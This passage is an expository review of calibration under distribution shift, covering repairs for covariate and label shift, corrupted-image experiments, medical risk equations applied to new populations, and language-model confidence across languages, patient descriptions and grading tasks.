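Label shift changes this chance too, but the new base rate alone determines how. In general, the chance can change by any amount in either direction, and by different amounts for different people. A shift of this kind affected the prostate cancer model discussed earlier, because a recorded family history meant a higher risk in ordinary clinics than in the trial.

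Afrin and Shihab prove that without further assumptions, no procedure can guarantee calibration from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Suppose everyone in two target populations has the same features and the same score, but a quarter of people have the outcome in the first population and three quarters have it in the second. Any procedure receives identical data in both cases, so it must return the same score q for both. Its error is |q − 1/4| in the first population and |q − 3/4| in the second. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. Neither more unlabelled data nor a better algorithm can lower this bound.

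The target's scores and base rate together do not determine the calibration error. In another of their examples, half the source population has a score of 1/4 and half a score of 3/4, and both scores are calibrated. One possible target is identical to the source. In another, the outcome rates are reversed, so people with a score of 1/4 have the outcome three quarters of the time. Both targets have the same distribution of scores and a base rate of 1/2, but the calibration error is zero in the first and 1/2 in the second.

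The theorem rules out a guarantee for every conceivable target, but repairs are still possible under some restrictions on the target. Covariate shift and label shift are two such restrictions, and a user with good grounds for assuming one of them can apply the matching correction. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (Bahi, 2026) examines another, for networks that classify items partly by their links to other items. In a simplified mathematical model, a change in how often links join items of the same class distorts all the scores uniformly, and a single temperature repairs them. But setting that temperature requires the classifier's accuracy on the target. Using an accuracy estimated without labels halved the calibration gap in simulations but was unreliable on five real networks, although using the true accuracy worked on all five.

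Published research can sometimes replace individual labels. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reweights a model's training patients using statistics from a meta-analysis, to bring the relation between features and outcome closer to that in the wider population. This improved average calibration on other groups of patients for three of five training cohorts treated with surgery alone, and for four of five that also had chemotherapy. It helped most where the original calibration was worst. The method works only if someone has already collected outcomes in similar populations.

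Where no such knowledge exists, the only remedy is to collect labels from the target and recalibrate on those.

### Telling the shifts apart

How the data arise is often the best clue to which shift assumption fits. Podkopaev and Ramdas associate covariate shift with features that cause the outcome, and label shift with outcomes that cause the features, as diseases cause symptoms. Many models use both kinds of feature, so neither assumption fits them neatly. A heart disease model, for example, might include smoking, which helps cause the disease, and chest pain, which is a symptom.

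Unlabelled data can show that something has changed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) proposes a test that compares a classifier's outputs on source and target cases. The test was designed for label shift, but covariate and concept shift can also trigger it, so a positive result doesn't identify the cause. A negative result doesn't rule out a shift either. As *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains, the chance of the outcome can change while the distribution of the features stays the same, and detecting that requires labels.

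Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. In the hospital example, 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it have the higher score. Under label shift, the share of target patients with the higher score must therefore lie between 20% and 80%. If it is 90%, something other than prevalence has changed. A share of 32% is compatible with label shift but does not establish it.

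A small labelled sample can be far more informative. Among 50 target patients with a score of 0.8, about 40 should have the disease under covariate shift but only about 25 under label shift, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The lender's shift from 0.31 to 0.27 would be much harder to detect because the standard error with 50 applicants is about 0.06.

With enough labels, the user can also check whether the AUC has changed. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Tasche notes that label shift doesn't change the AUC, because the distribution of scores among people with the same outcome stays the same. A clear change in the AUC therefore rules out pure label shift.

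Real populations rarely differ in only one of these ways. A second hospital may have older patients, a higher rate of disease and different habits of recording symptoms. The type of shift also depends on which features the model has. If the lender's files identify the members of A and B, the change at the new branch is covariate shift. If nothing in the files distinguishes them, applicants with identical files default 31% of the time at the old branch and 27% at the new one. As far as the lender can tell, this is concept shift, and the lender cannot compute the weights. This is why Tasche calls covariate shift "fragile". Label shift is more robust, because if the features have the same distribution within each outcome in both populations, so does any subset of them.

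Experiments by Afrin and Shihab show how much artificial shifts can differ from natural ones. They asked language models to grade answers and state the probability that each was correct, then used the records from 12 of these models to construct shifts of a known kind. The table gives the average Brier score on the target (lower is better).

| Constructed shift | Platt scaling fitted on the source | Matching repair, estimated without target labels | Matching repair, true weights or base rates |
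|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Label | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Concept | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

As the theory predicts, importance weighting corrected the covariate shift, EM removed part of the error from the label shift, and reweighting did not help with the concept shift. The covariate example was deliberately hard, with outcome rates that Platt scaling could not fit. Under a milder covariate shift, weighting made no difference.

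Neither repair worked when the researchers moved between real tasks, such as from mathematics problems to summaries. A classifier could tell the source questions from the target questions almost perfectly, so the two sets overlapped too little for importance weighting to help. After the researchers capped the largest weights, the rest were nearly equal, and the weighted map was no better than the ordinary one. The effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24 because the weighting had changed almost nothing, so the high figure was not evidence of good overlap. EM made the scores worse on average. Temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled target cases did best, although a temperature fitted on the source task came fairly close.

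## Recalibrated image classifiers and medical scores in new settings

Researchers need experiments to find out how much a shift harms a recalibrated model in practice. In image recognition, they can blur a photograph or add fog without changing its label, so they can measure calibration under shifts of any strength. Medical researchers have less control over the shift, but they can apply a published risk equation in another country and compare its scores with the patients' outcomes.

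### Corrupted photographs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of this kind. According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), it found that temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but often failed under even a moderate shift.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested whether newer networks behave the same way. They compared three older designs (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). They fitted temperature scaling, isotonic regression and two other recalibration methods on a tenth of ImageNet's validation photographs, then tested the networks on the rest and on 97 shifted versions of ImageNet. Ninety-five of these were made by applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur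 and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The other two contain unaltered photographs. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new ones collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 chosen because a ResNet gets them wrong.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were underconfident, the opposite of what Guo and colleagues had found in 2017. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

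Without correction, the newer networks' ECE fell as the corruption got worse, even as they made more mistakes, while the older networks' ECE rose. On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

Recalibration clearly helped the newer networks only up to the second level of severity. At levels 4 and 5, temperature scaling left EVA's ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than no correction, and the other three maps also raised it. Recalibration improved ConvNeXt's scores on ImageNet-V2 but made them worse on ImageNet-A. ResNet and the Vision Transformer improved on both sets, while the Swin Transformer hardly changed.

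### Why the correction can backfire

Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. Two hypothetical two-class models, one cautious and one overconfident, each have a temperature fitted on familiar images.

| Model and images | Correct | Original confidence | Confidence after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, familiar | 85% | 75% | 85% |
| Cautious, corrupted | 65% | 65% | 73% |
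| Overconfident, familiar | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Overconfident, corrupted | 60% | 90% | 78% |

The cautious model needs a temperature of 0.63, which raises its confidence. Its original confidence happened to be right on corrupted images, because the drop in accuracy offset its 10-point underconfidence. Recalibration raises its confidence on these images too, so the corrected scores are 8 points too high. The overconfident model needs a temperature of 1.7, which lowers its confidence. This reduces its calibration error on corrupted images from 30 points to 18, but the correction is still too small because it was fitted to familiar images, where a smaller one was enough.

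A fitted temperature below 1 is therefore a warning sign if the model will be used on poor-quality images. But it isn't a reason to prefer an older network, because Hekler and colleagues found that the newer networks had a lower ECE after recalibration than the older ones, even under severe shifts.

A hospital also cannot assume that a newer architecture will avoid overconfidence. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on 10,015 images of skin lesions and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose along with the number of mistakes, as it does in older networks. They conclude that the networks' robustness on ImageNet came from their training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar photographs, rather than their architecture, but they did not test this by varying the training.

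### Shifts where temperature scaling helped

The results are better for networks that start out overconfident. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE on six shifted test sets for networks with standard training.

| Shifted test images | No correction | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 23.5% | 17.2% |
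| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, corrupted | 25.8% | 36.2% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 12.2% | 6.2% |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Satellite images from other regions | 41.9% | 5.7% |

Temperature scaling reduced the error in five of the six cases, including all three natural shifts. It increased the error on Tiny-ImageNet, and did so far more for a network trained with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples and so discourages high confidence. That network's ECE rose from 15.4% to 47.6%. A temperature below 1 would explain both increases.

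Zhang and colleagues propose changing the training instead. Their method removes fine texture from some training images, because networks often rely on texture that a shift destroys. This can make the network underconfident on familiar images, so when a training step would worsen calibration on those images, the method removes the part of the step that would do so. Without recalibration, ECE was 9.0%, 8.5% and 12.4% on the three corrupted sets and 2.4% on the tissue images, all lower than with standard training and temperature scaling. However, mixup, a much simpler method that trains on blends of two images, achieved 2.6% on the tissue images, or 2.1% with temperature scaling.

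### Clouds over satellite images

Lehmann and colleagues studied the shift from clear to degraded images, which users of satellite images often face. They trained a linear classifier on the output of each of 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from everyday photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. The researchers fitted each classifier's temperature on 400 clear images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

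On clear images, the satellite encoders and the general-purpose ones had almost the same accuracy (about 84%) and ECE (0.034 and 0.038). At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell to 34%, and ECE rose to 0.400 for the satellite encoders and 0.241 for the general-purpose ones. Temperature scaling did not reduce ECE, which was 0.403 and 0.251 afterward. Importance weighting could not have helped either, because a calibration set of clear images contains no cloudy images to weight more heavily.

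These averages hide differences between encoders. At that cloud level, temperature scaling changed ECE by between −0.066 and +0.069, depending on the encoder. The largest increase was for Swin-Tiny, which had the highest ECE on clear images but the lowest under cloud. This increase would be expected if Swin-Tiny's underconfidence had kept its ECE low under cloud and scaling removed it. Across all the encoders, the ranking by ECE on clear images had almost no relation to the ranking under cloud.

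Two alternatives did somewhat better. Averaging five separately trained classifiers, known as a deep ensemble, reduced ECE at the third cloud level for 11 of the 15 encoders tested. The average reduction was about 0.04 for the satellite encoders but less than 0.01 for the others. For three encoders, the ensemble reduced ECE at the third level but increased it at the fifth. The other alternative replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which averages over many plausible classifiers and so makes less confident predictions. It roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108, so it would suit only someone who expects a lot of cloud.

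Leaving the 10% of images with the lowest confidence unclassified raises accuracy on the rest when the images are clear, but this benefit shrank to nothing as the corruption got worse, because many of the mistakes came with high confidence. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for signs of a shift in the encoder's features instead. They tested only artificial corruptions and encoders with no further training for the task, so fully trained models may behave differently.

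### A heart-risk equation in Singapore

When a medical risk equation is used in a new country, the usual fix is to refit its intercept and slope on data from local patients. This is Platt scaling on logits, where the intercept is the shift b and the slope is the factor a.

Lim, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations*, used a finer correction for the Pooled Cohort Equations, the US formula for predicting heart attacks and strokes that Barda and colleagues had corrected for Israeli patients. They started from the version for white Americans, which overestimated the risk for Chinese and Malay Singaporeans. Using data from 6,900 participants in one Singapore study, they compared predicted with observed ten-year risk at each age and derived separate corrections for men and women in each of three ethnic groups. They then tested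 the corrected equation on 8,385 participants in another Singapore study.

| Group | Predicted events, first study | Observed events, first study | Predicted events, second study | Observed events, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese men | 100.8 | 99.4 | 163.2 | 125.4 |
| Chinese women | 43.0 | 42.3 | 75.3 | 50.4 |
| Malay men | 85.8 | 92.3 | 239.1 | 232.9 |
| Malay women | 45.1 | 49.1 | 111.9 | 151.2 |
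| Indian men | 97.4 | 103.8 | 201.8 | 207.6 |
| Indian women | 59.1 | 63.3 | 115.4 | 110.3 |
| Everyone | 431.1 | 449.3 | 905.8 | 879.6 |

(The numbers are not whole because they allow for people whose follow-up ended early.)

In the second study, the equation predicted only 3% too many events in total, because larger errors in three groups mostly cancelled out. It predicted 30% too many events for Chinese men, 49% too many for Chinese women and 26% too few for Malay women. For the other three groups, its predictions were within 5% of the observed number.

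The participants in the second study were older, 58 on average instead of 45, and more of them had diabetes or high blood pressure. Lim and colleagues think this may partly explain the errors. Chance probably contributed too, because the corrections for Chinese and Malay women were based on only 42 and 49 events. Each of the three large errors is about two standard errors in size, by a rough calculation that allows for chance in both studies. Separate maps for small groups can therefore fail in a new sample even if the shift is mild.

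SCORE2 Asia-Pacific, a European heart model adapted to Asia, was corrected more coarsely, using national death rates and regional multipliers but no adjustment by ethnic group. Among Chinese Singaporeans in the lower three-fifths of predicted risk, its average predictions were more than double the observed risk. Lim and colleagues' corrected equation still had errors, but it was clearly better than both this model and the original US formula.

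### Diabetes equations in Ghanaian, South African and Swedish groups

Fortuin‐de Smidt, Wennberg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, applied five existing equations to 1,607 Ghanaians (some of them migrants), 515 Black residents of Soweto, South Africa, and 3,044 people in northern Sweden. The outcome, dysglycaemia (diabetes or the raised blood sugar that often precedes it), developed in 17.7% of the Ghanaians, 35.0% of the Soweto group and 27.5% of the Swedes. The table gives the average predicted risk divided by the observed risk, so 1 means the two match.

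| Equation | Ghanaians | Soweto | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Diabetes Risk Model | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Finnish score (FINDRISK) | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| French score (DESIR) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Framingham, without blood tests | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Framingham, with blood tests | 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.78 |

Most of these errors are very large. In Soweto, the Finnish score predicted an average risk of about 5% when the true figure was 35%. Geography explains only part of the error, because the equations were built to predict or detect diabetes, which is rarer than dysglycaemia, the outcome they were tested on here. The underestimates were generally smaller when the researchers tested the equations on diabetes alone. The African model also did no better in Africa than the European ones.

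Missing data explains the one large overestimate. More than three-quarters of the Swedish participants had no HDL cholesterol measurement, so the researchers left HDL out of the Framingham formula. Higher HDL lowers the predicted risk, so omitting it raised the scores. Among the 664 Swedes with a measurement, the ratio was 0.74 instead of 1.78.

Refitting the intercept and slope reduced the average gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal to at most 2.3 percentage points for the Ghanaians and Swedes and 3.4 points for Soweto. Refitting automatically makes the average predicted risk match the average observed risk in the data used for the fit, so the small remaining gaps are more informative than that match. With only two fitted numbers and at least 500 people, overfitting should be slight, but Fortuin‐de Smidt and colleagues do not report testing the refitted equations on other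 people.

The refit did not remove all the differences between men and women. Before the refit, the Finnish score predicted 8% of the observed risk for Ghanaian men and 22% for Ghanaian women, so no single multiplier could correct both, even though their observed rates did not differ significantly. The score also groups people by waist size, using cutoffs that adjusting the intercept and slope can't change. The researchers suspect that these cutoffs suit Black South African women poorly. Previous research suggests that a waist of about 92 cm marks a high risk for them, rather than the recommended 80 cm.

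The refitted scores also remained poor at distinguishing people who had the predicted outcome from those who did not, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.67. In Soweto, the decision threshold had to be about 30% or higher for using the scores to be better than giving everyone preventive help.

### The PREVENT equations

The American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations in 2023 to improve on the Pooled Cohort Equations. They predict heart failure as well as heart attacks and strokes, and they do not use race. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested the equations on 361,778 patients of Sutter Health, a health system in northern California. They divided each patient group into ten bands of predicted risk and measured how steeply the observed rate rose with the prediction. A slope of 0.84 means the observed rate rises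 by 8.4 percentage points when the predicted risk rises by 10.

| Group | Slope, all cardiovascular disease | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.18 | 1.11–1.25 |
| Black | 1.16 | 1.09–1.23 |
| Hispanic | 1.02 | 0.94–1.10 |
| Asian | 0.84 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Asian Indian | 0.99 | 0.90–1.08 |
| Filipino | 0.77 | 0.72–0.82 |
| Chinese | 0.73 | 0.67–0.80 |

The PREVENT equations tended to underestimate risk for Black and white patients and overestimate it for Asian patients as a whole. The predictions for Asian Indian patients were about right, so a single correction for all Asian patients would make their scores too low. Yan and colleagues conclude that PREVENT predicts accurately across diverse Asian and Hispanic populations, which seems too strong given a slope of 0.73 for Chinese patients. PREVENT did outperform the older equations in every racial and ethnic group. The study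 also excluded 339,715 otherwise eligible patients because they lacked a key measurement, and those patients may differ from the rest.

Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, reached a similar conclusion using data from 542,848 adults in southern California. PREVENT was well calibrated for Asian patients and for Pacific Islanders overall, but its calibration varied among Asian ethnic groups. The planned calibration checks in both studies were by race and ethnicity, not by sex, so they don't show whether PREVENT is equally well calibrated for men and women within these groups.

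Some calibration errors recur wherever researchers apply a score. In *Prediction performance and fairness heterogeneity in cardiovascular risk models*, Kartoun, Khurshid and colleagues (2022) tested CHARGE-AF, a score for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), in two US datasets and one British one. In all three, the calibration slope fell with age. In the largest dataset, which covered 4.75 million people, the slope was 1.22 for those aged 45 to 54 and 0.42 for those aged 85 to 90. A slope of 1 would mean that the differences between people's scores were the right size, so the score understated the differences among the youngest patients and exaggerated them among the oldest. A hospital that refits one slope for all ages would have to compromise between these groups.

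### Drift within a hospital

A model can also become miscalibrated while it is used in the same setting, as treatments, patients and record-keeping change. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, an analysis of intensive care units in Silesia from 2010 to 2020, distinguishes level drift, where all the risks rise or fall together, from structural drift, where the importance of individual risk factors changes. Refitting the intercept corrects level drift, but structural drift requires a new model.

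In the Silesian data, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death changed significantly over time, a sign of possible structural drift. But many of the changes offset each other, and a model tested on a later period kept a slope near 1 and ranked patients as well as before. Only the intercept had clearly moved, so the model needed a much simpler repair than the individual changes suggested.

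Other studies are too small to show much about drift. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* fitted a model to 155 patients treated for heart infections between 2008 and 2017 and tested it on 123 later patients. The model predicted that 27.3% of the later patients would die within 180 days, and 34.7% did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from an overprediction of 2.4 percentage points to an underprediction of 18.8, so the model's calibration may not have drifted.

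Even a clear decline in calibration may not be due to drift. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a model on 152 patients treated after the 928 used to develop it. The AUC was still 0.88, but the slope was 0.58 and the intercept −1.23, so the scores were too extreme and, on average, too high. Neither the outcome rate nor any of the six features had changed significantly. The cause may be a change in how the features relate to the outcome, but overfitting to the original patients would also make the scores too extreme.

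It is hard to say how often a hospital should recalibrate. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of medical prediction models, found that few studies followed a model for more than a year. Calibration often seemed to worsen over one to three years, although one model's calibration slope stayed stable for about three. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* reviewed ten studies that used records from 2010 to 2018. None trained on earlier years and tested on later ones, and none planned for recalibration. Testing on later years is difficult with this database because it shifts each patient's dates at random to protect privacy.

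## Language models' confidence across languages, patients and tasks

People use the same language model in dozens of languages, for many kinds of patients and on almost any task, so it is used on new populations far more often than a heart-risk equation is. Here the score is the model's confidence in its answer, and the outcome is whether that answer is right. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The groups are sets of questions, such as those written in Swahili or those about gay patients.

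### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it for a number, called its stated confidence. Another method uses token probabilities. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence score. A third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and measure how often the answers agree.

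Agreement needs a formula to turn it into a score. With four options, a common choice is

confidence = 1 − H ÷ log 4, with H = −Σ p × log p,

where p is the share of runs that chose each option. If eight of ten runs choose B and two choose C, the confidence is 0.64. So even if 80% of such answers were right, the model would appear underconfident, and part of any measured error may come from the formula.

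A model's token probabilities and the confidence it reports when asked can differ widely. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines 554 image-based decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, of which 53% were correct. The model's token probabilities averaged 97%, with an ECE of 0.442, while its reported confidence averaged 55%, with an ECE of 0.152. Both were similarly poor at separating right from wrong decisions, with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.65 respectively. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the token probabilities to 0.157, but this required a temperature of 16.5.

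A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own or the user's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), six open models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

A score may also be calibrated without depending on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and scored every answer by the chance of getting its question right. The score had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUC of 0.83, although it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. A clinic could use such a score to identify risky questions, but not to choose between two conflicting diagnoses.

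### English and other languages

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of open models, each with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their main test uses exam questions in English and human translations into 14 other languages, with the probability of the chosen option as the confidence score. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3, developed mainly for English, and Aya, developed for many languages.

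| Language | Llama 3, correct | Llama 3, ECE | Aya, correct | Aya, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 4.6% | 57.4% | 20.7% |
| Portuguese | 50.4% | 10.5% | 53.5% | 27.3% |
| German | 44.4% | 25.8% | 53.0% | 26.5% |
| Japanese | 43.0% | 28.4% | 46.7% | 16.3% |
| Swahili | 32.2% | 23.8% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
| Yoruba | 27.4% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 30.1% |
| Average without English | 41.5% | 23.1% | 45.5% | 26.8% |

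Llama 3 was well calibrated in English but generally underconfident in other languages. Aya was overconfident in every language. Llama 3 did little better than guessing in Yoruba, yet its ECE there was only 8.2%, so low accuracy did not always mean poor calibration.

Training on more languages may narrow the calibration gap between English and other languages. Qwen2.5, trained on text in 29 languages, had an ECE of 15.8% in English and 21.2% in other languages. Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, had ECEs of 12.1% and 13.7%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two generations also differ in other ways. A small gap can also result from poor calibration in English, as with Olmo3, whose ECE was 28.7% in English and slightly lower in other languages.

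Llama 3's Brier scores cast some doubt on the exact size of its gap. Its German Brier score was 0.249. An ECE of 0.258 implies a calibration loss of at least 0.258², or 0.067, which leaves at most 0.183 for refinement loss. With a refinement loss that low, Llama 3's confidence would have separated right from wrong answers about as well in German as in English, but the AUC was 0.65 in German and 0.80 in English, so at least one of these measures is probably wrong.

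The gap reappeared when Llama 3 had to write its own answers. On mathematics problems, the ECE of its stated confidence was 12.8% in English and 23.8% in other languages. The ECE of a score based on token probabilities was 18.9% in English and 42.9% in other languages. The gap nearly disappeared (11.0% against 12.6%) when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "true" as the score. On general knowledge questions, the gap with this method was still more than 12 points.

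### A remedy inside the network

Using one temperature for all languages reduced Aya's average ECE from 24.4% to 15.4%, because Aya was overconfident in all of them. It raised Llama 3's ECE from 22.4% to 23.4%. A temperature that suits Llama 3's English scores does not correct its underconfidence in German, just as a single correction curve cannot fit two groups that need different corrections.

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Zhou and colleagues measured calibration at each one. The last layer normally supplies the token probabilities, but the same output step also works on earlier layers, so the researchers could read off the probability of the model's final answer at each layer. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best somewhat earlier, from about the 24th of Llama 3's 32 layers, and then got worse.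 The researchers suspect that English-centred training shapes the last layers in particular.

Their remedy, LACE, uses labelled questions in each language to find the layers with a lower ECE than the final layer, then averages those layers' probabilities without changing the answer. This reduced the average ECE to 6.0% for Llama 3 and 11.4% for Aya. Adding isotonic regression lowered it to 3.1% and 3.5%.

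The last two figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because LACE had a separate isotonic map for each language while the main comparison gave the last layer one map for all of them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the separate maps. But the earlier layers also seem to help. Averaging one set of layers for all languages, with no correction map, halved Llama 3's ECE to 11.8% and raised its AUC from 0.64 to 0.74. Rescaling the last layer's scores separately for each language could not have improved their ranking within a language.

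However, LACE can make calibration worse in English. On the mathematics problems, it reduced Llama 3's average ECE outside English from 38.4% to 19.3% but raised it in English from 14.8% to 18.1%. The method also requires access to the model's layers, which companies that sell closed models rarely provide.

### One sentence about the patient

A patient's identity can change a model's confidence even when it is irrelevant to the medical question. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) took 2,364 questions about adult patients from US medical licensing exams and added one sentence to each, giving the patient's sexual orientation (heterosexual or homosexual), religion (Catholic, Muslim or atheist), or both. They analysed psychiatric questions separately because orientation is statistically related to some psychiatric diagnoses.

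They tested nine models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and two medical models, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and OpenBioLLM-70B. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a new order each time, and they calculated its confidence with the agreement formula above. The table shows the results for four of the models when the sentence said "homosexual".

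| Model | Correct, original question | Change in correct (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Change in Brier score | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −2.9 | −2.6 | +29.3% | 4.9%, 6.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −7.2 | −5.5 | +32.0% | 5.0%, 6.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% | −3.1 | −0.1 | +10.8% | 9.8%, 11.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −1.4 | −1.3 | +6.0% | 5.5%, 5.5% |

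The Brier score reflects accuracy and ranking as well as calibration, so its large increases don't by themselves establish what Testoni and Calixto call a "calibration crisis". OpenBioLLM's score rose by 32% from about 0.10, an increase of about 0.032. If the gap between confidence and accuracy were the same at every level of confidence, the calibration loss would be the square of the ECE and would account for only 0.002 of that increase. Uneven gaps could make its share larger, but most of the increase probably came from worse answers and ranking, since OpenBioLLM's AUC also fell, from 0.90 to 0.87. For Llama-3.1-70B, the same calculation gives 0.002 out of about 0.023. GPT-5.1's ECE did not change, so there is little sign that its calibration got worse.

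The effect on calibration is small but consistent. "Homosexual" raised the ECE of all nine models, by 1.6 points on average, compared with 0.5 points for "heterosexual", and it was the worse of the two for every model. "Heterosexual" is a fairer baseline than no added sentence, because almost any extra sentence seems to do some harm. "Heterosexual" alone raised the Brier scores of Llama-3.1-70B and OpenBioLLM by nearly 14%.

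Testoni and Calixto also conclude that combined identities harm models' performance more than single ones, but their results are mixed. Bio-Medical-Llama's accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the patient was described as "homosexual", 1.1 with "Catholic" and 5.6 with both. OpenBioLLM's accuracy fell by 7.2 points with "homosexual" alone, but by only 2.7 when the patient was also Muslim.

The problem isn't limited to multiple choice. When GPT-5.1 had to write its own answers, "homosexual" reduced its accuracy by 3.8 points, and its Brier score rose by 5.3%. In one case it correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to cirrhosis, then switched to a kidney disease caused by HIV once the sentence was there. Its confidence stayed high. (Another model, GPT-5-mini, graded these answers, and a doctor who checked a sample agreed with 89% of its grades.)

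Removing such sentences is not a reliable fix, because orientation is sometimes medically relevant and other details can imply it. A separate correction map for gay patients could lower a model's confidence to match its accuracy, but it would not restore the right diagnosis. Mentioning the orientation in the opening description instead of in a separate sentence halved OpenBioLLM's loss of accuracy to 3.5 points. The tests did not include reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

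### Moving a correction from one task to another

Companies increasingly use language models as judges that grade other models' answers. In a 2026 study, Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction to judges' confidence that was fitted on one task works on another. The study covers 13 judges and eight tasks, including school mathematics, programming, summaries and reading comprehension. Eight of the judges are small open models such as Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2b, four are open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and one is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

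A transfer means fitting a map on one domain and testing it on another. The main results come from the 448 transfers by the eight smallest judges, out of 1,176 in total. Harm means a higher Brier score than with no correction.

| Map | Fitted on another domain | Fitted on 16 answers from the target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | harm in 34% of transfers | harm in 12% |
| Temperature scaling | harm in 13% | harm in 9% |

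The main comparison, 34% against 9%, changes both the calibration map and the data. Temperature scaling was much safer than Platt scaling even without labels from the target domain, probably because Platt scaling's shift b picks up the share of correct answers in the source domain, which may be very different elsewhere. The fits were also fragile because each used only 24 answers. In a fifth of them, Platt scaling's slope fell almost to zero, so nearly every answer got the same score.

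These percentages are rough because each domain had only 40 answers, and each transfer was tested on 24 of them. The 95% confidence intervals run from 18% to 48% for Platt scaling from another domain and from 0% to 24% for temperature scaling with target labels. A map fitted on the target domain doesn't depend on the source, so its 448 transfers cover only 64 combinations of judge and domain. But the pattern held when the judges graded answers from a second model, with harm rates of 24% and 5%.

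Corrections fitted on another domain may hurt better judges more. For the four larger open models, Platt scaling fitted on another domain did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average Brier score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 answers from the target domain lowered the score by the same amount.

### What a gap in accuracy can predict

It would be convenient if a user could tell from the change in accuracy whether a correction will carry over. Afrin and Shihab prove that a large change can be a genuine warning. If the corrected scores were right on average in the source, then

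calibration error in the target ≥ change in accuracy − change in average score,

where both changes ignore the sign. Suppose 80% of the answers are right in the source and 50% in the target, while the average score falls only from 0.80 to 0.70. The calibration error in the target is then at least 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. But a small change in accuracy proves nothing, because errors at high and low scores can cancel out.

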